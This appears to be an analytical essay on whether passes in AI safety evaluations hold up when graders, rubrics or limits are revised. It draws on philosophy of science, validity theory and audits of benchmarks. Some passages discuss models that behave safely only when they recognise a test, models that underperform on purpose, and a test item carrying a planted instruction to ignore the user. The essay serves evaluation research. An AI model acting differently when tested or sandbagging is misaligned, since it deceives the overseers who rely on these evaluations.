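| | Grader A | Grader B | Grader C | Grader D | Grader E | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
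| *m* | 8 | 9 | 10 | 12 | 14 | Unsettled |
| *w* | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Passes on all five |

A model passes on all five if its highest count is at most 10, and fails on all five if its lowest count is above 10. Otherwise, its result is unsettled. The check takes fairly little work if the evaluators have kept the replies. To fail *w*, a grader would have to flag more than twice as many replies as the strictest one on the list.

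*m*'s three passes out of five don't mean that it has a 60% chance of being safe. The graders are not a random sample, and adding two slight variants of grader A would bring *m* to five passes out of seven.

"Unsettled" also describes the criteria, not a third grade of safety. Ordinarily, if it isn't true that *m* is safe, *m* is not safe. Wright shows that theories which define truth by lasting evidence have trouble with this principle, because the evidence may never favour either side. If "safe" meant passing under all five graders and "not safe" meant failing under all five, *m* would be neither. It seems better to report that the graders disagree and leave open whether *m* is safe.

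Passing under all five graders does not protect *w* against sampling error. Under the stricter decision rule that allows only 3 flagged replies, *w* passes under A, B and C but fails under D and E, so its verdict is also unsettled. Anyone who claims that a pass is robust therefore has to specify what the evaluators varied.

Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, count an answer as correct if it survives criticism. To compare language models on mathematics too hard for people to mark, they have models write the questions, answer them and criticize one another's answers. A criticism succeeds only if it identifies a specific fault, such as a counterexample, and the judges uphold it. Other models act as judges, and people decide the cases on which those judges disagree. The researchers stress that correctness in this sense is relative to the critics,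 the judges and the effort available, and that an answer that survives may still be wrong.

Their method works best where a critic can point to an error that someone else can check. In a safety evaluation, a critic could do this if a grader had passed an answer that contained a working recipe, but could hardly do it if the dispute were about how much help is too much.

### Surviving and being close to the truth

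Philosophers of science also use "truthlike" in a different sense, to mean close to the truth, which Popper called verisimilitude. He thought that scientists replace one false theory with another, which can be progress only if some false theories are closer to the truth than others. *Truthlikeness* (2001), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, uses the number of planets as an example. There are eight, so someone who says nine is wrong, but much less wrong than someone who says nine billion.

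Popper tried to define closeness to the truth by comparing what theories imply. On his definition, theory A is closer to the truth than theory B if A implies every truth that B implies, B implies every falsehood that A implies, and either A implies a truth that B doesn't or B implies a falsehood that A doesn't. In 1974 Pavel Tichý and David Miller independently proved that, on this definition, no false theory is closer to the truth than another false theory.

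To see why, suppose that A and B are both false and that A is closer to the truth. Because A is false, some falsehood *f* follows from it.

- Suppose A's advantage is a truth *t* that doesn't follow from B. Then "*f* and *t*" is a falsehood that follows from A, so by the definition it must follow from B as well. But then *t* follows from B after all.
- Suppose instead that B has a falsehood *g* that doesn't follow from A. The statement "if *f*, then *g*" counts as true in logic because *f* is false, and it follows from B because *g* does. By the definition it must also follow from A. But *f* follows from A too, and the two together give *g*. Mapping Ignorance's *Closer to the truth (1)* (2024) sets out this half of the proof.

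Both cases end in a contradiction, so A cannot be closer to the truth. For example, people who believe that there are nine planets and then learn that Mercury is the nearest to the Sun gain a truth, but they also gain the falsehood "there are nine planets and Mercury is the nearest to the Sun". Counting only the truths, as Popper was tempted to do, would make "there are nine planets, all made of green cheese" closer to the truth than "there are nine planets".

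Later philosophers have proposed better definitions, many of them based on similarity. Similarity is easy to define for a single count. If 14 replies are unsafe, an estimate of 13 is closer than an estimate of 8. But a close estimate needn't give a lasting verdict. If a model can have at most 10 unsafe replies and still pass, a grader that finds 10 when there are 11 wrongly passes it despite making a small error, while a grader that finds 2 when there are 5 correctly passes it despite missing most of them. Measuring closeness also requires knowing the right number, whereas the evaluators could compare five graders without knowing which of them, if any, was correct.

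### How thermometers improved without a true thermometer

If nobody knows the right number, it is not obvious how one grader could improve on another. The best reason to think it possible comes from the history of the thermometer. In The HPS Podcast's *Hasok Chang on 'Epistemic Iteration'*, Chang, a historian and philosopher of science at Cambridge, explains the puzzle he started from. A mercury thermometer is accurate only if mercury expands evenly as it warms. The obvious way to check is to plot the mercury's volume against the real temperature, but that requires a thermometer one already trusts.

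A thermometer's reading depended on the liquid in it. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on Chang's 2004 book, reproduces his table of readings from thermometers filled with mercury, alcohol and water. All three gave the same readings at 0 and 100 degrees, but when the mercury thermometer read 50, the alcohol one read 44 and the water one read 26.

People first judged temperature by how hot or cold things felt. They noticed that liquid in a glass tube rose when they felt warmer, and built thermoscopes, which show whether something is warmer or colder but give no numbers. They trusted these devices because the readings mostly agreed with their sensations, and then began using the readings to correct those sensations. If someone holds one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then puts both into the same lukewarm bucket, the water feels cold to the first hand and warm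 to the second, but a thermoscope gives a single reading. Isaac (2019) points out in *Epistemic Loops and Measurement Realism* that thermoscopes also show that caves are warmer in summer than in winter, contrary to how they feel.

Chang calls this process epistemic iteration. Investigators start from a standard they know is imperfect, use it to learn something, and then refine or correct it based on what they learned. He compares this to wearing scratched glasses and still being able to see well enough through them to notice the scratches.

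A remedy that Chang suggests for one of Daniel Fahrenheit's experiments shows the process in numbers. Fahrenheit wanted the temperature of a mixture of two fluids, but the mixing vessel had a temperature of its own, which affected the result. Ideally the vessel would start at the temperature of the mixture, which is what the experiment is meant to find. Suppose that the fluids are at 20 and 80 degrees, that by themselves they would settle at 44, and that the vessel accounts for a fifth of the total capacity to hold heat. The experimenter starts with the vessel halfway between the fluids, at 50, and measures

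0.8 × 44 + 0.2 × 50 = 45.2.

Repeating the experiment with the vessel at 45.2 gives 44.24, and repeating it at 44.24 gives about 44.05. Each round removes four fifths of the remaining error, even though the experimenter never knew the right answer.

Evaluators already do something similar. In *Beyond Omission*, human reviewers' answers were the standard for the grader, but the grader's disagreements with them led raters to revise that standard. Chang's account also explains what is wrong with the grader that flags every reply containing the letter *q*. It is consistent and easy to run, but a thermoscope that gave the same reading for ice and boiling water would also have been consistent, and nobody would have adopted it. A new standard has to agree with most of what people already accept before they have reason to let it correct the rest.

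Chang doesn't think this progress brings anyone closer to the truth. According to NYU's notes, he measures it by gains in qualities such as precision, consistency and scope, because nobody could check whether a standard was approaching the truth. When the steps converge, they give later scientists something stable to build on. They may also fail to converge, and Chang gives alchemy as an example of a dead end.

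Isaac thinks convergence can show more than this. In the early twentieth century, physicists measured Avogadro's constant, the number of particles in a standard amount of a substance, by very different methods. Jean Perrin used the random jitter of tiny grains in a liquid. Robert Millikan used the charge on oil drops, where the same jitter was only a source of noise. Others used the radiation from hot bodies or the blue of the sky. Because the methods relied on different assumptions and still gave the same number, Isaac concludes that the number reflects a stable feature of the world and not merely how scientists chose to measure it.

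Safety graders don't yet meet this standard. The five graders' values for *m* differ by a factor of almost two. The grading models in *Benchmark Factory* ranked the agents in the same order but gave them different scores, and Isaac doesn't count ranking alone as measurement. Agreement is also weaker evidence when the graders share assumptions. For example, five language models trained on much the same text could agree because they all read Hindi badly.

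### Which revisions are admissible

Whether a pass is stable depends heavily on which revisions count as admissible. If every revision is admissible, no pass is stable, because somebody could write a grader that flags every reply. Every pass is stable if the only admissible revisions are those that leave the verdicts unchanged. Less extreme choices can also change the result. If the evaluators removed graders D and E from the list as too strict, *m* would go from unsettled to passing under all the remaining graders.

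Wright leaves "improvement" of information almost as open. He argues that it is no less clear than the standards people already use to judge whether an assertion in the same subject is proper. That seems fair for chemistry, where specialists broadly agree on how to find out whether a recipe works. Evaluators agree much less about when partial help becomes too much.

If only repairs count as revisions, the fourth answer turns into the second. Calling a revision a repair implies that the old marks were already wrong, so surviving every repair would be evidence that the pass was right about an independent fact. Counting redefinitions as well avoids this, but makes a pass's stability depend on what people later come to care about. If evaluators in 2030 add a hazard that nobody has thought of yet, a pass from 2026 may not survive, and it is hard to see that as a fault in the pass.

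A more workable option is to set conditions on revisions before anyone knows which models would benefit. The evaluators could require a revised version to agree with the old one on a list of clear cases, such as full instructions for a nerve agent and a plain refusal to give them. They could also require each change to have a reason that doesn't mention any model's score. The clear cases rule out the letter-*q* grader and the one that flags everything. Graders A and E would both get these cases right, so the verdict on *m* stays unsettled. That seems correct, since the disagreement about *m* is real.

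### Stable passes that are wrong

Even with an agreed list, a pass that would survive revision could still be wrong about the system. In *Truth, Superassertability, and Conceivability*, Hoffmann argues more generally against any theory that defines truth as superassertibility. He argues that we can conceive of a falsehood that no further information would overturn, and of truths for which nobody could get grounds, such as exactly what matter a black hole contains. Edwards (1996), in *Anti-realist truth and concepts of superassertibility*, adds that many test procedures are not "sure fire" even under ideal conditions.

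The model *n*, which behaves well only when it detects a test, is a practical example. Its recorded replies are as harmless as *m*'s, so any grader that passes *m* for good reasons will pass *n* too. Re-scoring cannot reveal behaviour that the records don't contain. Somebody might still catch *n* misbehaving in ordinary use, so "*n* is safe" need not be superassertible even if *n* would pass under every reasonable grader. If evaluators want a pass that survives revision to be good evidence of safety, they have to vary the tasks and the set-up as well as the grader, which requires new runs.

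Wright thinks the idea that truth is superassertibility fits best in subjects where every truth could in principle be recognized, and he doesn't claim that it holds in every subject. Comedy is his clearest case, since it makes little sense to call a joke funny if nobody, however well placed, could ever find it funny. On many views morality is similar. The question of how much partial help is too much is somewhat like this too, and a verdict on it that survived all further reflection could hardly be wrong. For questions such as whether a recipe works, or whether *n* behaves differently when nobody is testing it, lasting agreement is only evidence of the truth.

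### Systems trained against the tests

Wright raises a further problem for definitions like Peirce's, on which a statement is true if and only if people would believe it under certain conditions. Such a definition goes wrong if bringing about those conditions could change whether the statement is true. For example, nobody would believe "conditions for inquiry will never be ideal" under ideal conditions. The definition therefore makes the statement false, and we seem to have proved from a definition that ideal conditions will one day arrive.

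AI tests can change what they test in a more ordinary way, because developers read the new criteria and train their next models to meet them. By contrast, mercury did not start to expand differently when physicists adopted a new temperature scale, and nothing in the mixing experiment put back the error that each round removed. Re-scoring *m* does no harm, because its recorded replies don't change.

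As an invented example, suppose that a model passes if at most 10 of its 1,000 replies are unsafe. The grader flags 8 unsafe replies and misses 6 others. Each revision lets the grader detect half of the unsafe replies it used to miss. After each revision, the developer retrains the model until the grader again flags only 8 replies, but the retraining introduces 2 new unsafe replies that the revised grader misses. The number missed goes from 6 to 3 + 2 = 5, then to 4.5 and 4.25, and approaches 4 without falling below it. The model therefore passes under every version of the grader, but the pass is always wrong because at least 12 replies are unsafe.

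A long run of passes is better evidence when the developer had no chance to train against the later versions of the evaluation. Evaluators can arrange this by applying new graders to replies they recorded earlier, or by keeping new tasks secret until they have run them.

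## The view that a pass certifies only what a validity argument supports

Even a pass on tasks that nobody could train for doesn't settle what we can conclude from it. On the fifth answer, a pass certifies a conclusion only as far as a validity argument supports it. A validity argument gives the reasons for drawing the conclusion from the result, and without such reasons nothing follows from 8 flagged replies in 1,000. *m*'s pass might be good evidence that *m* seldom writes out weapons instructions in English but poor evidence that it is suitable for a school.

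The idea comes from psychological testing, where people had long been drawing conclusions about intelligence or anxiety from marks on a sheet of paper.

### Validating inferences instead of tests

Psychologists used to validate a test by comparing its scores with some outcome they cared about. An employer might compare applicants' scores on a block-moving test with how well they later did the job. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) dealt with cases in which no outcome is good enough to validate the test against. In those cases, psychologists need to assess construct validity, the degree to which a score reflects the construct people take it to measure.

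In one of their examples, students' scores on a test correlate with how much their palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. That correlation is enough for someone who only wants to predict sweating, but someone who thinks the test measures proneness to anxiety has to rule out other explanations, such as academic ambition. If the test does measure anxiety, high scorers should also strike their friends as tense, and their scores should have little to do with social class. Predictions like these support that interpretation of the score when they come true, but when one fails, the fault may lie in the test, the theory of anxiety or the design of the experiment.

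Cronbach and Meehl concluded that "one does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences". They also held that anyone who rescores an old test has to validate the new scoring on fresh data, because it may just fit the peculiarities of the first sample. If the evaluators wrote the version 2 grader while looking at *m*'s replies, the count of 14 is no evidence that version 2 is the better grader, and they would need to compare the graders on replies they hadn't looked at.

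Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service, extended the concept of validity to cover what people do with a score. His *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) describes two main ways a score can mislead. The test can be too narrow for the construct it is meant to measure, as when a model that can delete files is tested only on its written replies. Or something irrelevant can affect the score, by making the tasks too hard for some people (a mathematics test full of difficult prose) or too easy (a reading passage that some pupils already know). Irrelevant easiness is the danger in a behaviour test. In a capability test the danger is irrelevant difficulty, because a model that fails the tasks due to a broken tool passes the safety evaluation.

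Shepard (2016) reports in *Evaluating test validity* that American testing standards now define validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support an interpretation of scores for a proposed use. Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, objects that this definition combines two incompatible concerns, what a score means and whether to use it. For example, knowing that *m* rarely gives dangerous replies doesn't settle whether a school should buy it, which also depends on what the pupils would use instead. Other critics hold that a test is valid if differences in the construct cause the differences in scores, whether or not anyone has argued that they do. An evaluator can accept this view and still need the argument, because nobody can directly observe what caused a score.

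### Kane's four steps from a score to a decision

Kane (1990), in *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, complained that psychologists had plenty of advice on how to collect evidence but little on which evidence to collect, so they were liable to collect whatever was easiest. Kane proposed writing down the reasoning that leads from the score to a conclusion or an action, and then looking for evidence on its most doubtful assumptions.

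The later form of this reasoning has four steps, which *Validation of educational assessments*, a guide for medical educators, explains in plain terms. They apply to *m*'s pass as follows.

| Step | What has to hold | Evidence it needs | Revision that breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring | The grader flagged the unsafe replies and no others | Checks against specialists, in every language | Repair of the grader |
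| Generalisation | These 1,000 requests show how *m* handles requests of this kind | A sampling plan, enough requests, repeated runs | Repair of the task set |
| Extrapolation | *m* behaves in ordinary use as it does in the test | Records of ordinary use, realistic set-ups | Redefinition |
| Decision | Behaviour this good is good enough for the proposed use | Who the users are, how bad one harmful reply would be | Limit change |

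If the six Hindi replies contain full instructions, the argument fails at the scoring step, and every conclusion that rested on the figure of 8 has to be worked out again. Evaluators also cannot assume that a grader will follow a new rubric. Reynolds (2026), in *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation*, cites an experiment in which language models acting as judges were given altered definitions of safety. They changed 5% of their verdicts on average, when the new definitions required changing more than 15%. Evaluators could therefore announce a new definition while their grader still applied much of the old one.

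Generalisation was weak from the start, because a long-run rate of 1.6% also fits *m*'s result. It would fail if the evaluators found that most of the 1,000 requests were rewordings of the same forty.

Cronbach and Meehl relay a point about coaching that is useful for extrapolation. If coaching improves pupils' schoolwork along with their scores, the test still measures what it should, but if it improves only their scores, the test is a poor measure. The same distinction applies when a developer retrains a model on last year's harmful requests. In a capability test, evaluators extrapolate from a model's failure on a proxy task to its inability to do the dangerous one. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, point out that this inference holds only if the dangerous task can't be done without the ability to do the proxy. A model that cannot write a laboratory protocol might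 still help an attacker find a chemist who can.

After a redefinition, this step fails for the new claim that *m* seldom gives even partial help in ordinary use, but the reasoning for the old claim about full instructions still holds.

The decision depends on numbers that no safety test contains, such as how many harmful requests *m* will receive. Suppose *m* gives harmful replies to 0.8% of harmful requests in ordinary use too. A school whose pupils send 2,000 such requests a year would get 16 harmful replies, and a teacher could follow up every one. A public service that receives 5 million would produce 40,000. *Advancing the assessment of clinical reasoning across the health professions* gives a similar example from medicine, where evidence that an exam is good enough to pass students on a children's medicine placement would not justify using it to license doctors.

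A validity argument can also fail at this last step. *Preliminary validity evidence for a platform-specific assessment tool for robotic setup* (2026) applies all four steps to a checklist for setting up a surgical robot. The scoring was sound, independent raters agreed, and the evidence partly supported the claim that the scores reflect real practice. The study concludes that the checklist is fit for giving feedback but not yet for accreditation.

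Writing the steps down shows where more work would help most. Suppose the evaluators give the steps probabilities of 0.95, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9, each on the assumption that the earlier steps hold. The whole chain then holds with probability 0.46. A perfect grader would raise that only to 0.49, while better evidence on ordinary use could raise extrapolation from 0.6 to 0.8 and the whole chain to 0.62. (The conclusion can be true even if the chain fails, which is why the earlier formula for P(safe | pass) had a second term.) *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (Kane, 2013) notes that more ambitious claims need more support. The evaluators can therefore also claim less, since "*m* gave few unsafe replies to these requests" needs only the scoring step.

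### What a low count may reflect

Reynolds applies this tradition to AI, holding that validity belongs to one interpretation and use of results from an assessment with a particular configuration, including the model version, instructions and grader. Recording the configuration isn't enough, because the record doesn't show what a later change has affected. The change might affect the correct answer, the model's behaviour, the grading or the way cases are sorted into types, and each calls for a different remedy.

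Reynolds built 18 test items about which words in a text count as an instruction. In one, a web page contains a command to ignore the user, and the model should summarise the page without obeying it. A language model that was shown the expected behaviour then graded 54 outputs. It agreed with Reynolds' own labels 67% to 98% of the time, depending on the question, but it missed every output that Reynolds had labelled risky. Agreement could still be high because most of the labels were the same. The trial is tiny and relies on one person's labels, but it shows that high agreement does not guarantee that a grader catches risky outputs.

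Reynolds also argues that scoring responses as "refused" or "answered" cannot distinguish a safe model from an incapable one. This problem could be large for agents. Suppose an agent attempts 50 of 1,000 harmful tasks but can finish only 5, while its successor attempts 20 and finishes 16. If the limit is 10 finished tasks, the older agent passes and the newer one fails, though the newer one is less willing to do harm. Those verdicts are right if the construct is harm done with today's tools, but reversed if it is willingness to do harm. The older agent might also fail the same evaluation after an upgrade to its software.

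In *The Evaluation Trap*, Kalaitzidis (2026) argues that every AI benchmark rests on a theory of what it measures, usually one that nobody has examined. People infer the capability from the score by relying on what Kalaitzidis calls the transferability assumption. To check a benchmark, Kalaitzidis proposes asking whether a system that lacks the capability could still satisfy it. The 1,000-request test fails this check because *n* passes the test even though it behaves well only when it detects one.

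Kalaitzidis wants benchmarks to identify the mechanism behind a performance, and it is hard to see how any test of outward behaviour alone could do that. (The worked example concerns machines that learn on their own, not safety.) A milder standard seems usable, in which evaluators list the known ways of passing without being safe and check which of them the test would catch. Kalaitzidis also worries that developers build for a benchmark until people define the capability by it. If everyone works with refusal rates for long enough, "safe" may come to mean a high refusal rate, and the extrapolation step will look secure only because the meaning of "safe" has narrowed to what the test measures.

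### When a model recognises the test

Extrapolation assumes that *m* would give the same reply if a member of the public sent the same request. A model that can distinguish tests from ordinary use might reply differently, even without any plan to deceive. Training may have made it more careful with requests that look like exam questions. In Messick's terms this is irrelevant easiness, because clues in the task let the model do well for reasons unrelated to how it usually behaves.

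Suppose *m* recognises 800 of the 1,000 requests as test material and answers all of them safely, so its 8 unsafe replies all come from the other 200. Its rate of unsafe replies to the requests it does not recognise is then 8 in 200, or 4%, four times the limit. If it recognises none of the 1,000, the grader still counts 8 unsafe replies, but the rate is 0.8%.

Psychologists have the same problem with people. Cronbach and Meehl mention studies that compare people's scores when they are told to answer truthfully with their scores when they are told to look good to an employer. The more the scores differ, the less we can infer from any one of them about a person's typical behaviour. Evaluators could likewise send *m* the same requests with and without the marks of a test. If the count rose from 8 to 40 without those marks, the pass would support no claim about ordinary use. If it stayed at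 8, the result would be reassuring only if the evaluators had removed the clues that *m* responds to, and they may not know what those are. Making the test more realistic might not solve this, because a detailed simulation has clues of its own.

In a capability test, the corresponding danger is that a model underperforms on purpose. Barnett and Thiergart thought in 2024 that nobody yet knew how to justify assuming that testers had drawn out everything a model could do by itself.

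### A pass as one premise in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, describe its parts as claims, argument and evidence. A much simplified case for *m* in a school might have these premises:

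1. Pupils' harmful requests are like the ones in the test.
2. *m* gives harmful replies to at most 1% of such requests.
3. A separate filter stops nine out of ten harmful replies.
4. The school can cope with 2 harmful replies per 1,000 harmful requests.

The pass supports only premise 2. When the count rises from 8 to 14, that premise looks false, but the case may still hold, because the filter would let through about 1.4 replies per 1,000 instead of 0.8. The school could keep the chatbot if the filter isn't also bad at Hindi.

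Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to make developers publish such assumptions and submit them to outside experts, and to halt development where the justification is inadequate. A school would have trouble writing its own case today. Barrett and colleagues note that developers of the most advanced models don't give customers safety cases for those models to use as a basis for their own. They also warn that time pressure and AI-written documents can produce a coherent case that nobody involved properly understands.

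### METR's review of an argument about automated research

Anthropic's February argument on automated research has much the same form. METR's review examines its main claims one at a time. Anthropic reasoned that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily replace an entry-level researcher at the company, and so could not fully automate AI research. From this it concluded that the model was unlikely to automate research in other dangerous fields, and that the risk was therefore very low. Because the automated tests had mostly saturated, the argument relied mainly on the survey of 16 staff.

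METR found problems with nearly every step of the survey. Anthropic had reported that none of the 16 respondents thought the model met the threshold, but five had initially given other answers, and one of those five never answered the question directly when Anthropic followed up. The lowest answer on the form was "<50% chance", so even a unanimous result would have been compatible with any probability below 50%. METR suggested adding an option for probabilities below 1%. Its own trials with software developers also led it to doubt that people accurately judge how AI affects their work.

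Other objections concerned what the survey could show even if every answer was right. METR thought Anthropic was probably right to assume that AI research was an early indicator for other fields, but wanted an argument for that assumption. It also raised an omitted possibility, that AI could run all the experiments while people chose the direction, and research might then speed up enormously without full automation.

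METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of the model and on months of public use without credible reports that the model was automating a dangerous field. On Anthropic's original evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed. (Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, but it neither did so nor removed anything.)

### Revising the argument

One objection is that people can revise a validity argument as easily as they can revise a grader. If a pass certifies one conclusion under the spring argument and another under the autumn argument, the original puzzle recurs. Kane describes the validity argument as a "meta-argument" about the reasoning from score to conclusion, and a sceptic could demand a further argument to support it. Messick (1990) accepted in *Validity of Test Interpretation and Use* that validation never ends, since validity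 comes in degrees and new findings can strengthen or weaken it.

The reply is that people can challenge and replace the premises of a written argument one at a time. METR (2026) published two versions of its review, one of the February report as it stood and one that allowed for corrections METR expected from Anthropic, and recommended the original. The correction about the unanswered question resolved one significant objection but did not affect METR's objection about whether AI research is a good indicator for other fields. A reader who learns only that "the evaluation was updated" cannot trace a correction like this.

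This works only for premises that somebody has written down. One of METR's most important objections was to Anthropic's unstated assumption that dangerous acceleration requires full automation. Outsiders could find this gap because the steps on either side of it were published, but a fluent argument can also hide such gaps.

Stating the premises also won't make people agree on what they want to measure. Cronbach and Meehl imagine one psychologist who means only open assault by "aggressiveness" and another who includes repressed hostility. Evidence that convinces the second that a test measures aggressiveness convinces the first that it does not. Cronbach and Meehl hold that anyone who rejects a test author's theory of the construct has to validate the test again for their own purposes. Two schools that disagree about partial help could therefore need different arguments from the same 1,000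 replies, and *m*'s pass might support one school's claim but not the other's.

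## What happens to verdicts when tests are revised

Researchers can see how a revision affects a verdict by re-scoring recorded outputs. Most studies of this kind report changes in models' scores or rankings, but these changes don't necessarily affect which models pass.

### When a pass survives

A revision can bring a model closer to failing by raising its count of unsafe replies, by lowering the limit, or both. Model *m* still passes under version 2 if *u*₂(*m*) ≤ *L*₂. Rearranging this gives

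[*u*₂(*m*) − *u*₁(*m*)] + [*L*₁ − *L*₂] ≤ *L*₁ − *u*₁(*m*).

The left side is the total shift toward the limit, and the right side is the margin by which *m* passed under version 1. So a pass still holds after a revision if its margin is at least as large as the shift.

In the 1,000-request example, *m* had 8 unsafe replies against a limit of 10, a margin of 2. The version 2 grader flagged 6 more, so *m* fails. The model *w* had 2 unsafe replies under grader A and 5 under grader E, a shift of 3 against a margin of 8, so *w* still passes. If the evaluators also cut the limit from 10 to 4, the total shift is 3 + 6 = 9, which exceeds the margin of 8, so *w* fails too.

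The order of two models depends instead on how much their shifts differ. If a new grader flags 6 more replies from each model, *m*'s count rises to 14 and *w*'s to 8. The order is the same, but *m* now fails. If it flags 1 more from *m* and 8 more from *w*, the counts are 9 and 10, so the models change places, but both still pass. A study that reports only whether rankings changed therefore doesn't show whether any passes did.

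Evaluators know the margin on the day of the test, but they have to estimate the shift. One way is to calculate how many unsafe replies the grader would have to miss for the verdict to change. If the grader raised no false alarms, *m*'s pass holds as long as the grader missed at most 2 of 10 unsafe replies, or 20%. In the example, the grader missed 6 of 14, or 43%. Another way is to look at how much actual revisions have changed scores.

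### The robot that never moved

VLA-Arena ranks vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into a robot's movements. It publishes each model's success rate and safety cost, which rises by 10 points for every listed mishap, such as an object falling over. Readers take a lower safety cost to mean a safer robot, so the benchmark is a test of behaviour. In July 2026 its developers rewrote the evaluator and labelled the revision "Bug fix (non-breaking change)".

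*Rewarding Success as Risk* is a November 2026 audit of that revision. Its simplest experiment left the robot standing still and recorded which objects each evaluator flagged as fallen. Across 5,720 checks, the new evaluator flagged nothing. The old one flagged 1,352 of 1,560 checks on teapots and all 1,950 checks on stationary obstacles, though nothing had touched any of them.

The old evaluator compared each object's position with a stored one. During set-up, the software placed the objects at random, stored their positions, and then moved everything to a fixed starting layout without updating the stored positions. The teapots therefore seemed to have turned before the robot did anything. A mistake in the order of the numbers describing a rotation also made the check trigger at about 11 degrees of turning instead of 29. The stored height of the stationary obstacles was about 7 cm too high,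 and the evaluator counted a drop of more than 5 cm as a fall. The mugs had correct stored positions, and the evaluator flagged none of them.

The old evaluator also penalized robots for fallen teapots only when they completed their task, which made more capable models look more dangerous.

To measure how this affected comparisons, the audit used both evaluators to score the same recordings of 500 runs by a model called π₀ and 600 by one called SmolVLA. π₀ had completed its task in 89% of its runs and SmolVLA in 36%.

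| Average cost per run | π₀ | SmolVLA | π₀ minus SmolVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old evaluator | 6.36 | 3.92 | 2.44 |
| Old evaluator without the charge for falls | 0.12 | 0.27 | −0.15 |
| New evaluator | 1.08 | 15.30 | −14.22 |

π₀ looks riskier under the old evaluator, and SmolVLA looks far riskier under the new one, although neither robot behaved differently. VLA-Arena has no pass mark, but if a buyer had accepted only models with a cost of at most 5, SmolVLA would have passed and π₀ would have failed under the old evaluator, and the new evaluator would have reversed both verdicts.

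The audit then tested its explanation on a harder setting. Before collecting new runs, it predicted how much each of three models would pay for falls from the still-robot experiment and the model's number of successes. The actual charges were 2% to 7% higher than predicted, which is close. (The audit doesn't claim that the reversal itself carries over to that setting.)

Published results rarely state which evaluator produced them, but the old code left a recognizable pattern in the results of another VLA-Arena test. It added a cost exactly once for every success, so a model's cost always equalled 10 times its success rate. Of the 30 leaderboard entries, 26 fit this pattern. That doesn't prove that the old code produced all 26, but the match would otherwise be an odd coincidence. The downloadable package and 14 of 18 public copies of the code still contained the faulty check.

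### Whether the new rule repaired the old one

The developers replaced the comparison with a test of whether an object tilts more than 30 degrees, which happens not to depend on the stored positions. The change resembles a repair, since a robot that never moves cannot knock anything over, but the developers left the stored positions uncorrected.

The two rules would disagree even if the old one had worked. Suppose the robot pushes a bottle off a shelf and it lands upright on the table. The old rule would count this as a fall because the bottle dropped more than 5 cm, but the new rule would not because the bottle hasn't tilted. The revision therefore fixes the error with untouched teapots but also changes the definition of "fallen".

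The table helps separate the two. Removing the old penalty for falls reduces the gap between the models from 2.44 to about zero, so this repair changes the verdict from "π₀ is riskier" to a tie. The repair accounts for only 2.6 of the 16.7 points by which the gap moved. Most of the rest comes from contact between the robot's gripper and obstacles, for which the new evaluator penalizes SmolVLA much more. The new evaluator also penalizes failed runs for falls.

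These contacts were real. In 79% of the SmolVLA runs that only the new evaluator penalized for contact, an obstacle had moved more than 2 cm or tilted at least 30 degrees, compared with 6% in a comparison check. But the new evaluator adds up contact penalties step by step, and a failed run lasts 300 steps while a successful one takes about 100, so a robot that fails has more time to accumulate cost. Looking at the recordings again can't settle whether that extra cost should count, because the answer depends on whether "safety cost" means harm per run, per minute or per finished job.

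In the audit, two copies of a language model judged short clips on which the evaluators disagreed, and both agreed with the new definitions more often. This is weak evidence, because the copies tended to make the same mistakes. The audit's main test of whether the new rules match an annotator's idea of "unsafe" was inconclusive.

### Changing the grader of unsafe replies

The closest thing to the 1,000-request example for chatbots is an experiment in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026). Zhang collected six models' replies to the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench, a public test, and had one language model grade them all under 12 different sets of instructions. All 12 defined a harmful reply in the same way, as one that gives specific, actionable information that enables the harmful behaviour. They differed in wording, in whether they told the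 grader to play an expert, and in whether they required it to assess a reply claim by claim.

The last column below applies an invented limit of 10%.

| Model | Lowest harmful rate | Highest harmful rate | Instructions under which it passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.3% | 37.5% | 0 of 12 |
| GLM-5 | 7.9% | 26.6% | 2 of 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.8% | 21.9% | 3 of 12 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9% | 17.7% | 6 of 12 |
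| GPT-4.1 | 3.2% | 5.2% | 12 of 12 |
| MiniMax M2 | 0.0% | 4.2% | 12 of 12 |

Three of the six verdicts depend on the instructions, but the ranking of the models hardly changes. Zhang compares the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated, and finds an average of 0.89. On average, about one of the 15 pairs of models swaps order between one set of instructions and another.

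No single allowance for grader error would suit all six models. A margin of 5 percentage points would be more than enough for GPT-4.1 but far too small for DeepSeek V3. Telling the grader to judge a reply as a whole instead of claim by claim also moved rates in different directions, raising DeepSeek V3's average rate and lowering MiniMax M2's. Evaluators who want to know whether a model's pass would hold if the grader changed therefore have to estimate the shift for that model.

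Most of the change in verdicts came from wording alone. The grader was consistently stricter when the instructions called it a "seasoned content safety specialist" than when they called it a "senior AI safety evaluator". The harmful rate moved by up to 39.6 percentage points for requests about copyrighted text, by 4.3 for chemical and biological requests, and not at all for harassment. This difference isn't surprising, because people can reasonably disagree about whether a paraphrase of a song infringes copyright, but it suggests that a pass on chemical weapons requests is less likely to change when the instructions are reworded than a pass on copyright requests. Zhang had no human labels to compare with and does not claim to know which instructions were the most accurate.

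*0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) studies the filters that guard AI models. Four language models graded the same stored replies to attempts to get around the filters. They disagreed about partial help, where a reply reconstructed the structure of an attack in runnable code but left out the harmful content. The study concludes that its absolute rates hold only relative to the grader, and that readers shouldn't compare them with rates from elsewhere. It argues that the disagreement doesn't undermine its claims, which compare two versions of the same request under one grader.

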